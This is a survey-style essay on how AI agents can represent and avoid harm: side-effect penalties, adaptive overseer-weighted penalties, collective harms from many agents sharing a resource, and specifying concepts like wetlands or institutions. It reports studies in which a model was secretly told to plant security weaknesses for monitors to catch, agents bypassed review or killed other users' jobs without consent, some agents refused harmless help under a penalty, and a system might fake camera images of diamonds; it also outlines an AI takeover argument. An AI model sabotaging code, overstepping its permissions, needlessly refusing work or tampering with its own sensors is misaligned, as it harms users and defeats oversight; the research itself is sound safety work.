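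Conveniently, nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay it is worth to avoid making something dirty. But the slack limits only how much the task can be delayed. With a slack of 5 seconds, the robot would dirty a priceless carpet as readily as a doormat if the detour added 6 seconds. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic, and they assume that each appears immediately after the action that caused it.

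### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that avoiding side effects is "a proxy" for avoiding harm to others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, quote this and try to do without the proxy. Their agent receives its ordinary reward r₁, multiplied by α₁, until it reaches a final state s′. There it receives an addition:

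α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

V(s′) is the reward that someone else can expect to earn from the state the agent leaves behind. The agent may not know who will come next or what they want, so it averages over several possible functions V, each with probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, measures only what the agent could still achieve.

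In one test, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that had a single key. The researchers added the second agent's reward, multiplied by a weight, to the first agent's reward while both were working. With a weight of zero, the first agent kept the key when it left, scoring −24 while the second agent scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it at any weight above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first.

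The weights can also cause problems. In another example, an agent that places a high weight on one neighbour's garden gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to walk further. To discourage damage without rewarding this kind of help, the designer can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

Obtaining the functions V is the harder problem. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave it open, and they also leave open how to handle agents whose rewards may be on different scales. In an earlier method, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, the agent instead imagines swapping places with the other agent and estimates what reward it would then receive itself. This works only to the extent that the two have the same goals, so a robot that doesn't eat would register no loss from throwing away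 somebody's lunch.

### A penalty weight that follows the record

Most of these methods need someone to choose a weight, and a weight that suits one week may not suit the next. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), Overman and Bayati adjust the weight after every action.

They start from the attainable utility penalty but replace its Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, which they call overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that gives an action a number. At each step the main agent considers several actions, including a cautious baseline a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty for action a is:

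Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good, as long as their scores for a harmful action differ from their scores for the baseline. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜ Δ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. The system then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

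The target α is the violation rate the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean steps cancel one violation, so the system settles at or below one violation in twenty steps.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average loss is at most:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

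λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so once the weight passes λ̄ it starts to fall, and it can never exceed λ̄ by more than η. The weight rises only when losses exceed the target, so a limit on the weight is also a limit on the excess losses. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the guarantee in this example is 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000.

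The proof holds even if an adversary chooses which situations arise. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, a harmless baseline that is always available, and at least one overseer that scores every other action differently from the baseline. It also assumes that the system sees every loss correctly, although the guarantee still holds with limited delays and random errors that average out to zero.

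The main experiment used 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a short attempt at each as the baseline, plus a medium and a long one. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security weakness in the long attempt. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read each attempt along with four random files from the project, then scored it.

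| Rule | Chosen attempts with a planted weakness | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the short attempt | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A weighted coin that picked the long attempt 9% of the time and the short one otherwise would also have let through about 5% of weaknesses, and it would have solved about 13.5% of the problems, roughly two fewer out of 300 than the system did. Unlike the coin, the system doesn't require anyone to know the right odds beforehand. In another test, the share of sabotaged long attempts jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. With a target of 5%, the system let through 6.1% during that stretch, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with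 an adjustable threshold.

The researchers also tried text adventure games that score unethical choices. In one game, a target of 15% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward, while a target of 5% lowered the rate to 6.2% but reduced the reward by about a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the game and judged the violations, so its judgments may have missed the same kinds of wrongdoing it overlooked while playing.

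A violation rate doesn't measure how much harm each violation does. In a comparison of the adaptive method with a fixed attainable utility penalty, an agent crossed a grid full of animals, and a step counted as one violation however many animals it harmed. In a pair of short runs, the adaptive method's harm totals were 61 in summer, when animals were plentiful, and 55 in winter. The fixed penalty's totals were 88 and 19, slightly less harm overall. Overman and Bayati defend the adaptive method's extra winter harm on the grounds that the agent explored much more. They also say that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it controls only a long-run rate.

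### Agents that do each other favours

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that share a code repository. Each agent has its own task and may edit only its own team's files. One agent's task needs a change to a file the other agent owns. A reviewer is supposed to handle such requests but stops responding after two tasks. The owner can still make the change, though nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing from helping.

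Other teams rely on the same files but have no agent present. In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks one of their services, but a more careful change would help the requester and break nothing. For example, one agent needs product codes padded to ten characters, but a shared function pads them to eight. The function's owner can change the width for every caller, or add an optional width setting that doesn't affect other callers. A favour counts as harmful if it is followed by failures in an absent team's tests, and those tests pass again once the favour is undone.

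Across four models, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks did harm. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25% and 75% for the other three.

The researchers then tried to reduce the harm by adding a penalty, which they tested with GPT-6 Luna on 200 trap tasks per condition. Under a scoring rule in the agents' instructions, everyone present lost 10 points for each test that failed for an absent team, and a running record showed the points lost. The penalty reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but favours also fell from 77.5% to 70.5% of tasks.

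Other agents received a report after each task instead. A basic report listed the failed tests, who had edited the shared files, and which file's restoration would repair the failures. A causal report also identified the exact item responsible, by restoring only that item and running the test again. With causal reports, 20.7% of favours did harm, and agents did favours on 87.0% of tasks. The published rates correspond to these counts:

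| Condition (200 tasks each) | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 34 | 107 |
| Basic report | 42 | 123 |
| Causal report | 36 | 138 |

The penalty and the causal report prevented about the same amount of harm. They differed by two tasks, which is not a meaningful difference in a test of one model. They differed more in how much harmless help the agents gave. An agent told only that it lost points can avoid losing more by refusing to help, and some did. In one case, the owner made a safe change without the penalty but made none with it. If the agent is told which line broke which service, it can make the change another way.

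Agents could also learn from the penalty's wording that absent teams existed and that their tests mattered, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of incentives from that of information. Every favour in the table still bypassed review. In a smaller test where the reviewer always responded, agents did no favours and 93% of requesters' tasks succeeded, compared with 54% when the reviewer went silent. A rule that agents should edit only what their own task needed also ended the favours, but requesters then completed none of their tasks when the reviewer was silent.

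### Harm that nobody has labelled

The absent teams in this experiment had written tests. Without a test for the broken service, the agents would have lost no points and received no report. The same objection applies to every learned penalty. The system learns about harm through some channel, such as an answer, a complaint or a failed test, and it assigns no penalty to harm that the channel misses.

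Most of these methods could miss the harm in emptying File 2, which an agent empties at 9 p.m. and a program needs at midnight. If the agent asks first, the user may say yes because she doesn't know about the program either. The file's survival so far is weak evidence that people want it kept if nobody ever had a reason to empty it. Saisubramanian's robot learns from effects that appear immediately, but the program fails three hours later. By then, whoever finds the failure may not connect it with the agent.

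The methods respond differently to a lack of evidence. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent doesn't change a feature if it is unsure whether the user would object, so the user may lose some time. In Overman and Bayati's system, a step with no reported loss lowers the penalty weight, so when damage goes unreported, the agent gives less weight to avoiding it. If people notice a random half of all violations, the system can hold the noticed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. The proof allows for random errors but doesn't cover this case, because missed harms always lower the estimate.

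Treating the unknown as forbidden is therefore the better default when damage is hard to notice, although the user then has to answer more questions. A crude impact penalty can serve a similar purpose. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman expected methods that consider other agents to complement such penalties. The example of the vase in the corner supports this expectation, since the penalties protected the vase when the learned preferences failed to.

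### Would well-learned values make a harm term redundant?

One could also object that if a system had learned what everyone affected values, it would not need a separate penalty for harm. It would already count a broken vase as a loss of the right size to the owner, so the penalty would count the loss twice and make the agent refuse things worth doing. The behavior of the agents with the shared key is consistent with this argument. Their reward contains no term for side effects, yet the first agent returns the key because its total includes the second agent's 90 points.

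The argument is sound if "values" includes how outcomes come about. In the earlier example of two treatments, 60 patients in 100 survive with either, but treatment B kills 20 who would have lived without it. Someone who objects to treatment B cares about how the deaths come about, so a system that had learned her values would have to compare each death with what would otherwise have happened. The designer could leave out the separate term, but the system would still be predicting harm as part of estimating value.

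Avoiding side effects this way also depends on how well the system has learned. In Shah and colleagues' rooms, the value learner beat both penalties when the train needed a battery, but lost to both when the vase stood in the corner, because the room held evidence of what Alice wanted only in the first case. A value learner can partly guard against mistakes by staying uncertain, as the robot did when it didn't know where Alice had started. That was easy in a room with a handful of features and a few possible starting points. An agent working in a company's files would have to allow for programs and people it has never encountered, which is much harder than writing a rule to copy a file before emptying it.

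## How can a system represent harm that no single action causes?

Suppose 100 agents share a stock, such as the fish in a lake, that collapses if they draw 60 or more units. Each agent draws one unit for its user, and the stock collapses. If any one agent had abstained, the others would still have drawn 99 units and the stock would still have collapsed. A test that compares each agent's action with what would have happened without it therefore finds no harm.

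Actual causation, the more careful test that Beckers and colleagues proposed, doesn't help either. It worked for the emptied file because we could hold fixed what the scheduled clean-up actually did. Here the facts we would hold fixed are the other agents' 99 draws, all of which happened. An agent that gives weight to other agents' future rewards has the same problem, because its own draw doesn't change those rewards.

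The test detects the harm only when it is applied to a group. If 41 of the 100 agents had abstained, the other 59 would have left the stock intact. But this is true of any 41 agents, so the calculation doesn't single out anyone.

### Does one more draw matter?

The New Statesman quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of the "Harmless Torturers". A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly turns up the current for each of a thousand victims. Every victim ends up in severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

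Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that individual acts in such cases do matter, because each has some chance of crossing a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so on average her purchase adds one chicken to the order. More generally, suppose *n* people do something whose total benefit is g and whose total harm is B, and one of them triggers all the harm. The expected value of each act is:

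(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n

This is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

The order in which people act doesn't matter. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, even the person who bought the fiftieth made no difference, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. A purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Similarly, an agent's draw from the shared stock matters only if exactly 59 of the other 99 agents draw. If losing the stock costs 1,000, the expected harm of one draw depends on what the agent believes about the others:

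| Belief about the other 99 agents | Chance that this draw is decisive | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of them from 0 to 99 is equally likely to draw | 1% | 10 |
| Each draws with probability 0.6 | 8% | 81 |
| Each draws with probability 0.9 | Less than 1 in 100 trillion | Practically 0 |
| All of them draw | 0 | 0 |

If a unit is worth 1 to the user, the agent should abstain in the first two cases and draw in the last two. So the warning disappears when overuse is most certain. Kagan accepts this result for his customer. If she knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens, her purchase does no harm. That seems right for one customer, but it is a dangerous rule for copies of one model. Each copy can predict that the others will reason as it does, so they all conclude that the stock is lost, and they all draw.

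Budolfson (2019), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences, partly because supply chains contain buffers. A buyer may therefore have good grounds to think that one purchase won't reach a threshold. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that the best arguments of this kind also apply to groups. If a buffer would absorb the restraint of everyone who might join in, the group has no reason to hold back either. This is a good reply where it applies, but it doesn't cover the shared stock, where restraint by one agent is useless but restraint by 41 agents would save the whole stock.

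The torturers are a harder case because there seems to be no threshold to cross. Kagan argues that there must be one. A victim asked whether he is in pain says no when the current is off and yes when every switch is on. If no step felt different from the one before, his answer could never change.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees with Kagan. According to *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023), she regards his argument as a form of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and thinks nobody can use it as a proof until someone solves that puzzle. In her version of another of Parfit's cases, 10,000 people each add a pint of water to a cart for 10,000 thirsty men, so each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that in some cases like this an act has no chance of making a difference. In *Participation,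 Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, she argues that an act can still be a meaningful way of contributing to an outcome.

Kagan's picture seems to fit budgets, server capacity and fish stocks better. At some point, catching one more fish is one too many, even if that point depends on the weather and nobody can find it. Nefsky's picture fits harms such as annoyance. If 1,000 agents each send the same official a polite reminder, her inbox becomes unusable, but it would be strange to look for the one email that made it unusable.

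### Judging a policy instead of an act

An agent could ask what would happen if every agent in its position did the same. Anthropic recommends a similar exercise in Claude's constitution, in which the model imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". Some requests are too dangerous to grant even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer. Anthropic adds that this exercise can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

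With a small change, the exercise can protect a shared stock. The agent has to imagine all 1,000 responses happening in the same world and work out their combined harm. If it works out the harm of each response separately and takes the average, it will still get zero.

Even then, "draw" and "don't draw" are both bad policies. If all the agents draw, they destroy the stock, and if none do, 59 usable units go to waste. If each agent instead draws at random with a probability of 0.47, the risk of collapse is below 1%, but on average 12 usable units are left over. They would do better if they were numbered from 1 to 100 and only the first 59 were allowed to draw.

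*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether giving agents numbers helps a group complete more jobs. Each agent in a group of nine chose which resource to request, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups averaged 6.00 jobs without numbers, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Gemini also did best with different numbers, while Haiku always chose the same resource. Sol's agents requested the resource Haiku chose about as often with shared numbers (160 of 216 requests) as with different ones (158). So the different numbers helped by spreading choices within each group, not by changing the agents' overall preferences.

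A policy covers only the agents that follow it. If 60 of the 100 agents run on another company's model and all of them draw, the other 40 can abstain without saving anything. Kagan also points out that asking "what if everyone did that?" leads us to condemn harmless acts, which is hard to reconcile with judging acts by their consequences.

### Giving each agent a share of the harm

Another approach divides the loss equally, so each of the 100 agents is responsible for 10 of the 1,000. Averaging each agent's contribution over all possible orders of the agents gives the same figure, because each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making the sixtieth draw. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The shares add up to the whole loss, so they are useful for dividing a bill afterwards.

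Equal shares are a poor guide to action. Kagan gives an example in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. An equal share credits each person with five lives, so the fifth appears to do more good by joining the others than by saving someone else who will otherwise die. In the same way, an agent assigned a harm of 10 for drawing on the stock would give up something worth 9 to its user, even if the stock was certain to collapse anyway.

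### Quotas and gauges

An operator could instead issue 59 permits and block any draw without one. The agents then need no model of the lake, because they aren't authorised to draw without a permit. But whoever sets the quota has to know that the limit is 60 and decide which 41 users go without. The operator also has to stop users from collecting extra permits by running extra agents.

A quota can make voluntary restraint pointless. Venkatesh describes this effect in schemes that cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. If a household buys fewer carbon-intensive products, the suppliers need fewer permits, but other firms buy the spare permits and total emissions stay the same. Some environmentalists therefore buy permits and cancel them. Likewise, if an operator sets too high a quota for agents, a careful agent can't correct the mistake by leaving its permit unused unless it can also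 cancel the permit.

A gauge that shows how much agents have already drawn from a shared stock can turn a collective harm into an individual one. Suppose agents draw one unit at a time and stop when the gauge reads 59. If one agent ignores the gauge and draws the sixtieth unit, the stock collapses, but it would have survived if that agent had abstained. So under the ordinary counterfactual test, that draw caused the whole loss.

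A shared gauge works only if its reading is up to date. If the gauge reads 50 and 20 agents check it at the same moment, each sees room for one more unit, and together they raise the total to 70. Software can prevent this by making each agent reserve its unit before the next agent checks. That isn't possible for a fish population that biologists count once a year. Someone also has to know beforehand that a quantity, such as the number of fish, is worth measuring.

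### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when agents for different people share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and used up to five models in each. They compared a single coordinator serving every user, separate agents for each user that could message each other, and separate agents that could not. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

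The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, in three of the settings.

| Setting | What the score measures | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers sharing the machines that test code before a release | Value of merged fixes, compared with the best possible plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
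| Patients sharing a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did.

The computing budget is the most similar of these to the shared stock. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million units of model output from a budget of 100 million. Teams did badly partly because they spent the budget on jobs that never finished. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Without messages, Opus 5 teams achieved only 7% of the best possible value, and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 2%.

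Some agents also killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A system that considers only the group's total can therefore approve of harm to individual users, although checking agents one at a time can miss harm to the group.

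Each setting had its own remedy. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which improved Claude teams of every size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In the clinic, adding three instructions, including one to book a visit before ending the call, raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, again above the coordinator.

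In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the request in view when ordering in only 47–67% of runs. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block.

These results don't prove that separate agents are bound to do worse. The coordinator had the advantages of seeing everyone's requests and making all the decisions. The losses also differ in kind. In the group bookings, one agent placed the order that ignored the request, so an ordinary test could assign the harm to that agent. Because the computing budget had a fixed limit, agents could waste it but couldn't destroy it. People whose agents meet by chance in the same booking system may also have nobody they all trust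 to run a coordinator.

### Could well-behaved systems wear out the world?

Some critics think AI safety research has overlooked the much larger shared stock of electricity, minerals, forests and oceans that AI development draws on. Every agent could behave well in every conversation while the industry as a whole used up what people depend on. The critics also warn that safety measures rely on working institutions, reliable power and intact supply chains, and may fail if these are lost.

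Demand for electricity and metals is growing, and better efficiency won't reduce the total if people use AI much more as it gets cheaper. The rest of the critics' argument is weaker. They concede that nobody has added up the minerals needed for both AI and the move away from fossil fuels, so they can't say how far the total exceeds what mines can supply. They also give no worked example of a safety measure that resource shortages would defeat. Even if they are right, an agent deciding whether to run one more search can do little to help. If an emissions cap already covers the power station, the electricity the agent saves only frees permits for somebody else. Governments and companies that decide how much to build have far more influence.

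A more extreme argument, called *substrate-needs convergence*, concerns a future AI able to maintain and modify itself. It concludes that such a system would eventually destroy all biological life, even if it started out with goals that people had chosen well. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which come down to this:

1. No system can foresee all the effects of its actions, including the effects of repairing, upgrading and copying its own parts.
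2. Some parts will therefore change in ways that happen to help them persist and spread, and natural selection will make those parts more common.
3. Stopping this process takes more control than any system can have.
4. Machines need physical conditions that living things can't survive, and machines will win the competition.

No part of the system has to intend any damage. *The Control Problem*, an earlier statement of the argument, distinguishes it from worries about what robots might plan, because the argument concerns physical effects that the system doesn't track. *Lenses of Control* relates the argument to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek survival and resources. It adds the claim that an unstated tendency to expand will eventually override the system's stated goals.

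The limits on prediction are well established, and selection favours parts that spread, provided they pass on their changes. The third step is weak. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves proving this step outside its scope, and the argument's defenders and critics agree that it depends on this step. Instead, the essay offers a comparison with three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. This shows that some systems are hard to predict, but control doesn't always require prediction. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

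Critics reply that small errors need not build up. Engineers use safety margins and backups to keep very complicated systems running with few failures, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. Critics also ask how long the process would take, since a danger that needs a billion years to develop matters little in practice. Defenders answer that a door panel blew off a Boeing aircraft despite the company's checks, and that a system that keeps rewriting itself is harder to check than an aircraft. The accident shows that control can fail, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

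The fourth step is also weakly supported. The essay calls the incompatibility of machines and life uncontroversial because chip-making involves deadly heat and chemicals. But factories keep both contained, and people live nearby. The step needs the further claim that machines would spread until there was no room for anything else, which again depends on nobody being able to stop them. Researchers could test part of the argument by simulating programs that copy and alter themselves, with and without other programs monitoring them, to see whether the fastest spreaders always take over. If monitoring held them back even in a simple simulation, defenders of the argument would have to explain why the real world is different.

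## Can the things that harm concerns be specified?

An agent can deliberately spare a fish stock, a family, a newspaper or a wetland only if its model of the world represents that thing. The model may not represent the wetland at all. Even if it does, people may disagree about where the wetland ends, which changes damage it, and whether a heron counts for its own sake or only because somebody likes to watch it. Attainable utility preservation uses auxiliary goals so that designers don't have to name such objects, but it protects the heron only if one of those goals depends on the heron.

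### Finding the wetland in the model

Programmers can protect a file by name because the computer already keeps a list of files. A neural network learns its own way of describing the world, and no list shows which of its numbers stand for a family. A model's *ontology* is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding which of them correspond to a particular real thing.

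The LessWrong article *ontology identification* illustrates the problem with an AI system that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has an exact definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But suppose the system learns by searching for any program that predicts what its camera will record. The best program might contain a detailed simulation of the room in a format nobody can read. The programmers could check its predictions against the camera's output, but they would have no rule for extracting the amount of diamond from the simulation. Rewarding the system for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, because it could put such pictures in front of its own camera.

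An agent that tries to minimise complaints has a similar loophole, since it can make complaining harder. The article suggests restricting the system to models with a known structure, such as causal models. Programmers could then look for whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. For a wetland, they might look for the common cause of the water readings, the satellite images and the bird counts.

### When the model changes

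Even if programmers find the right part of the agent's model, the agent may later replace that model with a better one, in which its goal may have no clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and in its model temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms in the old sense.

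De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state s of the new model into a probability distribution φ over the states t of the old one. The new state's value is then the average value of the old states it resembles:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

De Blanc chooses φ together with a translation in the other direction, picking the pair that lets each model predict the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a state into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should end up roughly where the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

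He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The computed translation matched each end with the corresponding end and split the middle cell of the five about equally between the two old middle ones. Only the right-hand end kept a value of 1, which is the desired result.

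The answer is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand in the second of the four cells. The same translation gives the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although nobody chose to give the middle cell half the value. With people, such a split would be a moral judgement. Suppose an agent's model first tracks households and later tracks individuals and the ties between them. A student who lives away during term might be counted as half a member of her family, and the agent would then give half weight to harming her.

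De Blanc says his method is ad hoc and impractical for large models. Discoveries in physics are also a remote worry for an office agent. According to the LessWrong article, though, the problem is likely to arise much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent something it already knows about. For example, a monitor might watch a feature inside a model that represents customer data, and retraining could change what the feature covers. The agent could ask people what its goal now means, which seems sensible in an office, but the article notes that in the extreme case the agent might no longer be sure what counts as a person.

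### Do systems trained on human data share human concepts?

Any current language model can describe a wetland and explain why people protect one, so the diamond example may seem dated. The optimistic view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to roughly the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth argues that if this hypothesis is badly wrong, even "do what I mean" fails, because the system can't represent what the person means. He assigns about a 10–20% probability to the pessimistic view, which he attributes to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

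Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than that description. He expects an AI system to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, but to differ more from people on concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind, among which he includes "easy to understand" and human values. Another commenter answered that a system has to represent what people value in order to predict what they do. That seems right for a system that regularly deals with people, though it can represent someone's values without giving them any weight.

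In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when one agent's concept is sure to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables must account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice can guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever his are, exactly when hers can be worked out from either observation alone. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, measuring one chunk doesn't help you predict another.

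"The wetland is flooded" might roughly pass this test, because a water gauge at either end would show it. "The family is worse off" probably fails, because a mother's bank statement doesn't show that her son has lost his friends. An AI system may still have a concept that fails the test, but there is no guarantee that it does. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that some sets of observations have no variable that passes.

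Researchers have looked for shared concepts in real networks too. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on one representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected earlier measurements for network width and depth. After the correction, models' representations still matched on which items were close neighbours, but there was little evidence that their overall layouts matched. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed that evidence, so the question is open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that relations between items matched at both small and large scales, but exact distances matched much less. For example, two models might both place a marsh closer to a bog than to a car park, but differ in how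 much closer.

These studies compare models with one another, but models could agree among themselves and still differ from people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found signs of this. They asked 21 language models for associations with 293 abstract nouns and sorted the answers into sensory, emotional, social and purely verbal ones. The models gave more verbal associations than people do and mentioned emotions and inner states less. No model's pattern correlated with people's above 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The leading models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

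The models did much better when the question named the dimension, such as by asking how strongly a word relates to emotion or morality. The best one then reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it unprompted as people do. An agent that empties a file may likewise have the knowledge that doing so is harmful, but not use it unless asked.

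Concrete things seem easier to specify than abstract ones. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colours that people and vision-language models associate with words. The best models matched people well on "banana" and "pig", but models diverged sharply on "danger" and "hope". Models may also divide a scene differently than people do. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that AI models' rules for visual puzzles mentioned objects less often than people's rules did, and rows and grid cells more often. Colours and puzzles are only indirect evidence about harm, but if the gap between concrete and abstract concepts carries over, an agent should recognise an injured heron more reliably than a humiliated colleague.

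### Where a wetland ends and what damages it

Suppose an agent that manages a farm's drainage knows what a wetland is and plans to drain five hectares of marsh. The plan would destroy half of the ten-hectare marsh on the farm, but 1% of the 500 hectares of wetland along the river. An agent that measures harm by the share lost could make almost any damage look small by treating a large enough area as the thing harmed, so someone should set the boundary before the agent makes its plan.

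A larger boundary can also make the damage look worse. If most of the river's fish breed in those five hectares, the worst of the damage appears only at the scale of the river. The agent would need to consider both scales and how the marsh connects to the rest of the river.

Even with a boundary, the agent needs a way to tell which changes are damage. Some marshes dry out every summer, and an agent that kept such a marsh wet all year to prevent change could kill plants that need the dry season. A designer could compare the marsh with its normal range over past decades, count the species that survive, or measure what people get from it. These standards can conflict. For example, a reservoir would supply more water to people but flood the marsh. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) mentions that a designer could try to make an AI system maximise the fitness of ecosystems,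 but the designer would first have to choose a measure of fitness.

Harm to institutions is easier to specify in one respect, because many institutions have rules for changing themselves. A workable standard is to count a change as damage if it bypasses those rules. For example, a club changes but isn't damaged when its members vote to double the fee. If an agent that keeps the accounts doubles the fee without a vote, the members have lost their say, even if they would have agreed. An agent can often check whether a change followed the rules by looking for minutes or an approval.

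That standard misses harm from changes that were properly approved. Suppose a committee agrees to let an agent replace its weekly meeting with a vote by email. Decisions become faster, but new members no longer hear the arguments, and after a year few of them understand how the committee works. No vote or record would show whether the committee has been damaged or has just changed. A list of harms may have an entry for public services, as AgentDoG's does, but that entry doesn't determine whether a case like this counts as harm.

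It often helps to translate damage to an institution into losses for the people who rely on it, because this gives the agent something to estimate. However, it is easy to overlook people who will need the institution later. For the wetland, counting only losses to people would also leave out harm to the heron, unless someone enjoys seeing it. Any boundary will need revision too. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that high-level concepts split, merge and get new names as people find better explanations.

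### Which beings count for their own sake

A being has moral standing if it counts for its own sake. Better data about herons can show what hurts them, but not how much anyone ought to care. Baum uses "standing" more narrowly, for those whose ethical views a system takes into account. He argues that designers have to decide who has standing at the start and can't "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure for deciding already includes some beings' views and leaves out others'. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to extend it.

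Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Driving faster saves them time but harms almost everyone else through pollution, and those people have no say if the car learns only from its occupants. He cites a study in which a car's programming changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13%.

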